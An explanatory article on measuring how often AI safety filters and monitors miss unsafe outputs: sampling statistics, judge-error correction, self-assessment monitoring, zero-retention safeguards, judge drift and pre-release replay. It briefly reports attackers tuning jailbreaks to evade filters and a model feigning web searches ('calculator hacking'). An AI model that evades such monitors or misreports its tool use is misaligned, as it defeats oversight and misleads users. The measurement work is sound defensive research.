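Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them unsafe, and its filter has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The filter flags about 1,900 exchanges a day. A few months later, it flags only about 1,450. The table shows two possible explanations. (For simplicity, assume that the model answers every unsafe request that the filter misses.)

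| | Abuse has halved | The filter has got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchanges | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Unsafe exchanges flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Unsafe outputs that reach users | 50 | 550 |

Eleven times as many unsafe outputs reach users if the second explanation is right rather than the first. Reviewing every flag wouldn't show which one is right, because the flags contain the same mix of unsafe and harmless exchanges in both cases.

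User reports don't reliably show how many unsafe outputs get through. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures harmful content. They note that people under-report many harms, that some don't report content they went looking for, and that rare kinds of harm produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the measured amount of harmful content correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports are probably even less complete for chatbots, because the only person who sees an unsafe answer is often the one who asked for it.

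Some traffic never passes through the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed these chats in a risk report in August 2026. A sample drawn from the biology filter's log would have missed all of them. The tester should therefore sample from the record of all answers the service delivered, including answers from a fallback model and the part of a streamed answer that a user read before the filter cut it off.

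### What finding nothing in a random sample means

The simplest method is to pick delivered answers at random, have a judge label them, and calculate the share that are unsafe. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* random answers include no unsafe ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

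If a tester labels 10,000 random exchanges and finds nothing unsafe, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that would be about 3,000 unsafe outputs a day. Finding one unsafe output in the 10,000 isn't much more informative, since the 95% interval then runs from about 25 a day to about 5,600.

Suppose 100 unsafe outputs get through each day, or one in every 100,000 exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain none of them about 90% of the time. To find 100, enough for a fairly precise estimate, the tester would have to label about 10 million exchanges.

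The formula also assumes that the exchanges are independent. If the 10,000 exchanges come from 500 long agent sessions, and each session tends to be either entirely harmless or entirely unsafe, the effective sample size is closer to 500 and the upper limit is about 0.6%.

### Sampling risky traffic more often

A tester can find more unsafe answers with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious exchanges more often. Each exchange needs a risk score *s* from some classifier, perhaps the filter's own score or one from a different detector. Dobi and colleagues turn the score into a sampling weight. For a chatbot, where each answer counts once, their formula reduces to

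*w* = *s*ᵞ + ε

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and γ = 0 gives a plain random sample. The small constant ε gives every exchange some chance of being picked, even if its score is almost zero. The probability *p* of picking an exchange on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The raw share of unsafe answers in such a sample is far too high, because the tester went looking for them. To remove the bias, the tester divides each item by its selection probability. With *y* equal to 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the estimated rate is

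rate = Σ (*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ (1 / *p*ᵢ)

In *m* draws, an exchange with selection probability *p* appears *m* × *p* times on average. Each appearance counts for 1 / *p*, so the exchange contributes *m* on average, whether its score was high or low. Statisticians call this method the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator.

Suppose there are 10,000 unflagged exchanges, of which 100 have a high risk score and 9,900 a low one. The tester gives each high-scoring exchange a weight of 99 and each low-scoring one a weight of 1, then makes 200 draws, about half of which come from each group.

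| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 | 9,900 |
| Selection probability per draw | 1 / 200 | 1 / 19,800 |
| Draws | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers found | 20 | 0 |
| Sum of *y* / *p* | 4,000 | 0 |
| Sum of 1 / *p* | 20,000 | 1,980,000 |

In the raw sample, 10% of the answers are unsafe. The estimated rate is 4,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.2%, which means about 20 unsafe answers in the 10,000 exchanges.

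This estimate is unbiased over many repetitions, but any single sample can give a result far from the true rate. The standard formula for the margin of error gives an interval of about 0.1% to 0.3%. But if one of the 100 low-scoring draws had been unsafe, the estimate would have been 1.2%, six times as high. By the earlier rule, finding none in 100 draws is still consistent with a rate of about 3% among the low-scoring exchanges, or nearly 300 more unsafe answers. The standard formula does not account for this possibility because it estimates the spread from the unsafe answers the tester happened to find.

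Risk-weighted sampling therefore works well for unsafe answers that the score ranks as suspicious, but poorly for those it ranks as harmless. This is a particular problem if the tester uses the filter's own score, because a jailbreak that lowers the score to almost zero puts the exchange in the group the tester samples least. A score from a different kind of classifier is safer. Collecting data for longer also helps, since sampling 10,000 low-scoring exchanges a day for 30 days would lower the upper limit for that group to about 0.001%, or 100 a day in 10 million.

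Favouring high scores too strongly can make the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population of 300,000 items in which about 0.5% of views went to violating content, and drew samples of 10,000. Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few unlikely draws with very large weights dominated each estimate.

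A risk score that becomes less accurate over time does less damage. When the researchers made the simulated score much less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, though its interval widened by 63%. An operator can therefore retrain the classifier that supplies the score and still compare new estimates with old ones.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

At these sample sizes a model usually does the labelling, and when unsafe answers are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them. Let θ be the true rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge will report a rate of

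measured rate = *r* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly labels 0.09% of all answers as unsafe and wrongly labels another 0.1%, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

θ = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

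Here that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*, the judge's false-positive rate. With the same measured rate of 0.19%, the true rate would be about 0.16% if *f* were 0.05%, and about 0.04% if *f* were 0.15%. Distinguishing between these two values of *f* takes tens of thousands of harmless answers that people have checked. If the measured rate is below *f*, the formula gives a negative number, which means the test can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

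If a filter lets through one unsafe answer in 100,000, a judge like this one is almost useless alone, because about 99% of the answers it labels unsafe would be harmless. In practice, people can check every answer the judge labels unsafe. In a random sample of 100,000 answers at the original true rate of 0.1%, the judge would label about 190 unsafe, and reviewers would read only those and confirm about 90. Dividing 90 by the judge's recall of 90% gives an estimate of 100 unsafe answers in the sample, and this doesn't require knowing *f* precisely.

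The judge's recall needs just as much care, because the filter missed every unsafe answer in this sample, and such answers may be harder for the judge to catch than those used to measure its recall. If the judge catches 90% of ordinary unsafe answers but only half of those the filter missed, the 90 confirmed answers imply a total of 180, not the 100 that the 90% rate would give. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring both error rates on a subsample drawn by the same method as the main sample. The rates then apply to the right mix of content, but the subsample must still contain enough unsafe answers to estimate recall.

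An estimate of the misses also gives the filter's recall on live traffic, with a margin of error. If reviewers confirm 900 catches and the interval for the misses runs from 40 to 250, recall could be anywhere from 78% to 96%. The judge has to label catches and misses the same way, which is difficult when the filter blocks a prompt before the model answers, because there is no output to label. The tester can either count unsafe requests in both groups or run the blocked prompts offline with the filter off.

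### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used these methods daily for more than a year, across several policies. Its system measures the share of all views that went to posts breaking a given policy, so a violating post seen by 10,000 people counts 10,000 times as much as one seen by a single person. Pinterest multiplies the terms in both of the estimator's sums by the number of views, and is more likely to sample widely seen posts.

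Pinterest's enforcement models supply the risk scores, but a separate language model labels the sampled posts, following a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest adopts a measurement, it compares the language model's results with the majority vote of three people, and afterwards it keeps sending a random subsample to human reviewers. These checks matter because models differ a lot. For one policy, Dobi and colleagues found that one model's recall was 14 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, and another's was 4 points above it.

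With the same number of labels, weighting samples by risk as well as views yielded 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues measured these gains in live operation at Pinterest, but they keep the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful content users see.

A chatbot operator would find the same measurement harder. Many people see the same Pinterest post, so one label can account for thousands of views. Nearly every chatbot answer is new and has one reader, so a label usually accounts for a single view. Chatbot conversations may also include private information, such as someone's medical history or a company's source code, whereas Pinterest's labelling model receives posts and their metadata without users' identities.

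For each post it samples, Pinterest records how views divide by country, part of the site and age of the content, so it can calculate a separate rate for each group from a single sample. A chatbot operator could do the same for languages, models and types of customer. The rates for small groups would be much less precise, because each would be based on only a few unsafe answers.

### Searching with a second detector

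Operators can also look for misses by running a different detector on the traffic that the filter passed. The later stages of a typical filter cannot serve as this detector, because they receive only what the first classifier flags.

The best choice is a detector that fails on different inputs than the filter does, like the probe that Cunningham and colleagues paired with an external classifier. A second copy of the filter, trained on the same data, would mostly make the same mistakes.

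If two detectors did fail independently, an operator could estimate how many unsafe exchanges both had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the filter catches 900 unsafe exchanges and a second detector catches 500, including 450 that the filter also caught. The filter caught 90% of what the second detector found, so its recall should be about 90%. That implies about 1,000 unsafe exchanges in total. The two detectors together found 950 of them, so both missed about 50.

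Detectors rarely fail independently, because a disguise that gets past one tends to get past the other. Suppose another 1,000 unsafe exchanges use a code that neither detector can read. The calculation still gives a total of 1,000 and a recall of 90%, although the true total is 2,000 and the true recall is 45%. When two detectors tend to miss the same exchanges, the method underestimates the number of misses, so an operator should treat that estimate as a minimum.

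A first search for security incidents can miss a case. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests to see whether its models had got into real computer systems, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

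Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful check on a detector, but with only four, a search that finds half of all such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. Claude also never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first scan didn't flag. An operator searching user conversations for unsafe outputs that a filter missed would face the same problems.

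### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Running a second large model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude replies with a brief record of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, plus a one-sentence reason. This method needs less compute because the processed conversation is already in memory and Claude writes only a few more words.

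凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, reports that it requires less than 2% extra computation. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation. Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

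On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model with written instructions for the task, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and its false-positive rate was 1%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. This is strong evidence that the other safeguards had missed something important, but it doesn't establish how much misuse remains undetected.

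The 78% measures agreement with another detector, so the true recall could be quite different. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them and 200 harmless ones, and self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the classifier flagged. Those 780 include only 580 harmful conversations if all 200 false alarms are among them, or 780 if none are. Self-assessment might also have caught anywhere from none to all of the 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

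The way Anthropic trained the method makes the upper end of that range less likely. Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model and, according to the news report, can inherit that model's blind spots. If the stronger model also supplied the reference labels, as it probably did, it and Claude would tend to miss the same conversations, and their agreement would be high even on a type of misuse that neither could detect. Claude also assesses conversations it took part in, so a disguised request that it answered might also get past its assessment. Measuring true recall would require people to label a random sample of the conversations that both detectors passed, and the 3 / *n* limit would apply to that sample too.

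Some evidence suggests that self-assessment generalizes beyond its training examples. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell. But recall depended heavily on model size, rising across four sizes from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same 1% false-positive rate. An operator who compared flag counts from a small model and a large one might conclude that the large one attracted more misuse, when it only detected a larger share.

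A flag from this system doesn't necessarily mean Claude produced an unsafe output, because the system can also flag harmful requests that Claude refused. Most flags may also be wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% false-positive rate produces more than 100 false alarms for each correct flag. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. This is a sensible way to find the worst offenders, but it would miss someone who got a single dangerous answer.

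Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block answers. In a test of real-time blocking, self-assessment lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording triggered a block and try another. When the system records its verdicts silently, attackers can't learn from them. The flags are also more useful for measurement, because people haven't changed their behaviour to avoid them.

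### Traffic that the provider can't keep

All these methods require storing conversations and looking at some of them later. Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated systems can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't draw a sample afterwards, have people check a judge's labels, or run a better detector on last month's traffic.

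Zero retention also hides misuse that appears only across many exchanges. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request may look harmless when a judge reads it alone. Because the unsafe-output rate counts exchanges one at a time, it could be close to zero while the attack goes ahead.

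In response, from 9 June 2026 Anthropic required organisations with zero-retention agreements to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models. It left consumer plans unchanged because it already kept those users' conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms.

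OpenAI took the opposite position to Anthropic's in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related exchanges. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

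Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in November. Customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Pogorelec reports that the alerts go to the customer's security team and don't include prompts or answers. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers.

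These systems restore the ability to detect misuse across sessions, but they don't let the provider measure how well its filter works. A provider that receives only alerts can't check whether they are correct, so it can't calculate precision, and it can't have people read unflagged exchanges to estimate recall. If it also can't train on the filter's mistakes, it may have to wait to correct them until the same mistakes appear in traffic it is allowed to read.

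A provider that can't sample traffic from customers such as banks and hospitals can still measure the rate on the rest. But these customers use AI models differently from the public, so their rate may differ. Suppose the provider can sample 7 million of its 10 million daily exchanges and estimates that 70 unsafe outputs get through in that traffic. At the same rate, the other 3 million would add 30, but at ten times that rate they would add 300. Anyone who publishes an unsafe-output rate should therefore also report the share of traffic that could be sampled.

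Customers could fill this gap because they hold the conversations. A bank could draw a risk-weighted sample of its own traffic, have its staff check the judge's labels, and send the provider only the estimated failure rate, its margin of error and the number of exchanges. The provider wouldn't need to read any prompts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such an estimate in its announcement.

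## Has the filter's effect changed over time?

A filter's effect measured in March may not hold in September, even if the filter hasn't changed. The guarded model, the users or the judge may have changed, and any of these can move the measured unsafe-output rate.

### What can move the rate

On live traffic, the unsafe-output rate is roughly the product of three shares:

unsafe-output rate = (share of requests that are unsafe) × (share of those that the model would answer unsafely) × (share of those answers that the filter misses)

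The figures below are invented.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that are unsafe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those that the model would answer unsafely | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those answers that the filter misses | 25% | 50% |
| Unsafe outputs per 100,000 exchanges, filter off | 20 | 10 |
| Unsafe outputs per 100,000 exchanges, filter on | 5 | 5 |
| Marginal effect of the filter | 15 | 5 |

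The unsafe-output rate is unchanged, but the filter's marginal effect has fallen by two-thirds. The filter now misses twice as large a share of the unsafe outputs that reach it, but fewer reach it because the new model refuses more. If the operator later switches to a less cautious model, unsafe outputs will jump. To tell whether the filter's effect has changed, the operator has to keep estimating the unsafe-output rate with the filter off, usually by replay, as well as the rate that users experience.

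Six kinds of change can move the measured rate:

- A new version of the guarded model, or new standing instructions to it, changes how many unsafe requests it refuses.
- Retraining the filter changes what it misses and what it blocks by mistake. Anthropic's filter flagged more harmless coding requests after one update and fewer biology requests after another, though its users need not have changed.
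- A different threshold trades misses against false alarms.
- A new policy changes which outputs count as unsafe, as when Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code.
- A different judge changes the measured rate but not the number of unsafe outputs.
- Users learn new jailbreaks, follow the news and bring new kinds of work to the product.

### Separating the causes

To separate these causes, the operator needs to save a sample of exchanges from each period and record the version of the model, its instructions, the filter, the threshold, the policy, the judge, the judge's prompt and the software that sends text to the judge. The operator can then change each component while holding the others fixed.

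| Suspected cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Guarded model | Run the same saved prompts through the old and new models |
| Filter or threshold | Run the old and new filters on the same saved exchanges |
| Policy | Have one judge label the same answers under both policies |
| Judge | Have the new judge re-score old answers |
| Users | Run old and new prompts through the same model and filter |

Some of these tests become impossible if the operator waits, because providers retire old models. Saving the old model's outputs preserves at least one side of the comparison.

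The operator can get a quicker answer by rerunning a frozen regression set, a fixed collection of prompts and exchanges, after every change. Users can't affect its results, so if recall on it falls, the cause is in the system or the judge. Results on a second set, refreshed each month from recent traffic and newly reported jailbreaks, also reflect changes in what users do. If recall holds on the frozen set but drops on the refreshed one, users have probably found something that the filter doesn't recognise. If recall rises only on the frozen set, the developer may have trained on its items or tuned the filter to them. A frozen set also becomes less useful with age, since a filter that already catches everything in it can't score any higher.

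### When the judge changes without notice

A judge is usually a language model that another company can update at any time. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how compressing language models affects biased answers, used two model judges, Claude and Gemini. A day after the first scoring, the researchers gave both judges the same 150 answers again. Gemini had labelled 75 of them as endorsing a stereotype the first time. The second time, it removed that label from 24 and added it to none. The likely cause was the command-line program that passed the answers to Gemini, which had updated itself overnight and was adding about 520 tokens before the researchers' prompt.

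The update could have reversed a result. For one uncompressed model, the measured rate of endorsing answers fell from 12.5% to 8.5% on re-scoring. A compressed version of the model, scored the same day as the re-scoring, had a rate of 11.2%. Compression would have seemed to reduce biased answers by 1.3 percentage points compared with the old figure, but it seemed to increase them by 2.7 points compared with the same-day figure. Both samples were small, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers then kept the program at one version and turned off automatic updates. For comparisons that spanned the update, they re-scored a "bridge" sample of the older answers on the same day as the newer ones.

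A planned upgrade of the judge model can do more damage. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of research papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, while rerunning the same version changed at most five verdicts. Newer judges aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested three upgrades of open models that score research proposals, and two of the new versions gave higher average scores.

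Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change because each needs a different repair. If every score moves by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same, the operator can adjust the threshold. If the ranking changes, the operator has to re-score the old items, because no adjustment to the old scores will recover the new ones. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the operator shouldn't use it. One Mistral upgrade gave 93% of the proposals an identical score while writing a specific justification for each. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before relying on it. They set the test's cut-offs after seeing much of their data, though it then correctly diagnosed two further pairs of judges.

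All this evidence comes from judges of bias or research quality, so the shifts in safety labels may be larger or smaller. The same precautions still apply, because a safety judge is the same kind of model and can change in the same ways.

### A rise that came from the judge

Suppose a small team labels 5,000 delivered answers each month, drawn at random from the riskier part of its traffic. In April, the judge marks 100 as unsafe, or 2.0%. In May it marks 150, or 3.0%. The rise of 1 percentage point has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The team installed a new version of the filter on 3 May, so the new version appears to be worse.

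The judge's provider also released an update in May, so the team has the updated judge re-score April's saved answers. It marks 148 of them as unsafe.

| | April's answers | May's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2.0% | |
| New judge | 2.96% | 3.0% |

With the same judge for both months, the rise is only 0.04 points, with an interval from about −0.6 to +0.7, so nearly all of the apparent rise came from changing judges.

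The team still has to find out which judge is right, because the new one may be catching more unsafe answers or wrongly flagging more safe ones. Re-scoring changed 72 labels in April's sample, 60 from safe to unsafe and 12 from unsafe to safe. People read those 72 answers and agree with the new judge on 60 of them. The team therefore keeps the new filter, corrects April's rate to about 3%, and notes that its earlier figures were probably too low as well. If the readers had agreed with the old judge, the team would have returned to it and used it to re-score May.

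The interval is consistent with a real worsening of up to 0.7 points. Running both versions of the filter on the same saved exchanges would give a more precise answer, because any difference would then come from the filter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) makes this kind of check continuous. The operator sets aside a few hundred human-labeled answers, called anchors, and has the current judge re-score one at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge can widen or narrow the gap between its scores and the human ones.

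Li detects a change in the gap by treating each re-scored anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new score multiplies it:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap))

The stake λ is set before the new score arrives. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers changes in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the team looks. Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. When Li repeated one after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

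With 200 anchors, Li's method detected a real switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on a second. In a test with a simulated, harsher judge on the first dataset, the method made the right diagnosis in all 60 runs with 200 anchors. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team that re-scores too few anchors may therefore roll back a filter that still works.

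### Shadow deployment and staged release

The safest way to compare a new filter with the current one is to run the new one as a shadow deployment while the current one keeps blocking. Both filters process the same exchanges at the same time, so a change in users can't explain any difference between their results. People or a judge then label a sample of the exchanges on which the two disagree.

Small teams can do this without building anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode that reports what the filter found but takes no action, much like Azure's "annotate" setting. The trial should last long enough to cover ordinary variation in traffic; Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month.

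A shadow deployment can't measure how people react to being blocked. Attackers get no feedback from the new filter, so they don't adapt to it, and ordinary users don't rephrase or complain. A staged release can measure these reactions. The operator turns the new filter on for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with written conditions for stopping at each stage. Assigning whole users or organisations to the new filter is better than assigning single exchanges, because otherwise someone it blocks could try again a moment later and get the old filter.

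If the operator chooses the early users at random, everyone else forms a comparison group, and a news event or a new jailbreak will affect both groups alike. But staged releases are much better for measuring false alarms and complaints than for measuring rare misses. Suppose the old filter lets through 10 unsafe outputs per 100,000 exchanges and the new one would let through 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator would have to label about 470,000 randomly sampled exchanges in each group. Sampling risky exchanges more often, as Pinterest does with posts, would reduce that number.

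### Is it acceptable to leave some people without a filter?

Switching the filter off for a random group would give the cleanest measurement of its effect on people. The operator can estimate in advance how many more unsafe outputs this would let through. With the March figures above, a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and withholds the filter from 1% of them would deliver 15 more a day, or 420 over four weeks.

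Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on what the outputs are and who they harm. If they are mild insults between adults, 420 more might be acceptable in exchange for learning whether the filter does more good than harm. If they help with biological weapons, the victims would be strangers who never agreed to take part, and even one could be too many. The same objection applies to sexual content involving children, and to self-harm content when some users may be minors or in crisis.

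Medical researchers face a similar problem, and they commonly hold that a randomized trial is ethical only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better. By that standard, an operator may test an unproven filter against no filter, but it shouldn't withhold one that already works well. One could reasonably argue, however, that turning on an untested filter for everyone is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. A filter can also do harm, such as by blocking a nurse's question about overdoses, and nobody will discover that harm without measuring it.

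The operator can usually avoid the dilemma. Without showing unsafe outputs to anyone, the operator can use replay to estimate how many the filter stops. To measure the effects on users, the operator can compare two working filters, or give every group the new filter, starting on randomly assigned dates. If a group without a filter is still necessary, it should be small and made up of informed adults, and the operator should still block the most severe categories for everyone. The operator should also decide beforehand which result would end the trial early.

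### Predicting a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations

A new guarded model may change the unsafe-output rate more than any change to the filter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to predict such changes. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
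2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed model judge, and treat the rates as a forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories, including harassment, help with violence, and lying about tool use. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for two of the releases afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

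They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had scored zero and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much less decisive difference.

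The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its average error was slightly larger by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An operator doesn't know before a release which group a category will fall into, so the simulation is probably most useful as a warning that a category's rate may be about to change a lot.

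Its largest error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was generating the answers with a different sampling pipeline from the one used for real traffic, a problem they have since addressed. Without any differences between the environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also too low for 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content, and for an operator relying on them, a low forecast is more dangerous than a high one.

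They found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks within a single release than it changed from one release to the next. The opposite was true for the categories with the largest changes, and OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the weekly variation. Still, anyone who compares only the week before a launch with the week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the launch. Comparing several weeks on each side is safer.

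OpenAI has started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews, according to a post with the same title. Outsiders can try a less accurate version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The researchers' forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

The study measures only how models behave, but researchers could extend its method to predict a filter's marginal effect on a model that nobody has used yet. They would run the filter over the simulated exchanges and compare the rates of unsafe answers with it off and on. The sample would have to include prompts that the old filter blocked, since the new one might let them through. It would also have to be very large, because GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 answers. Replaying 200,000 conversations would produce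 about 32 such answers, and if the filter stopped 16 of them, its true relative reduction could be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

### Detecting drift without labels

Labels take time and money, so operators also look for signs of drift in data they already have. The flag rate is the easiest to watch, but it doesn't change when the filter misses a new kind of unsafe exchange. Operators can also compare the distribution of the classifier's scores with an earlier one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a monitor on four classifiers. It detected 87% of the shifts, but most of these replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, an unusually obvious change. Leong points out that the monitor detects changes in scores, not drops in accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated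 the monitor.

An overall measure can also miss a change in one category. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a toxicity classifier on online comments from a later period than its training data. The measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30, but the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 points. The alarm level may have been too high, because a second dataset also stayed below it even though missed toxic comments rose by 13 points. Measuring those misses required labels, which a live service would have to wait for.

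Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the classifier's mistakes without labelling live traffic. They train two small probes on the classifier's internal activations, using examples labelled under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is a miss, and the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. The monitor then counts doubtful verdicts with a cumulative sum:

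*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if verdict *t* looks doubtful and 0 otherwise, and *k* is slightly above the usual share of doubtful verdicts. Suppose 2% of verdicts normally look doubtful and *k* is 3%. The sum then keeps falling back to zero. If the share rises to 5%, the sum grows by about 2 per 100 exchanges until it reaches the alarm level.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated attacks by mixing in a growing share of exchanges from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on. The monitor detected all ten categories in every run and raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. A separate test covered 100 episodes of drift. Labelling a few hundred fresh exchanges and refitting the probes restored the earlier standard in 79 of them, without retraining the classifier.

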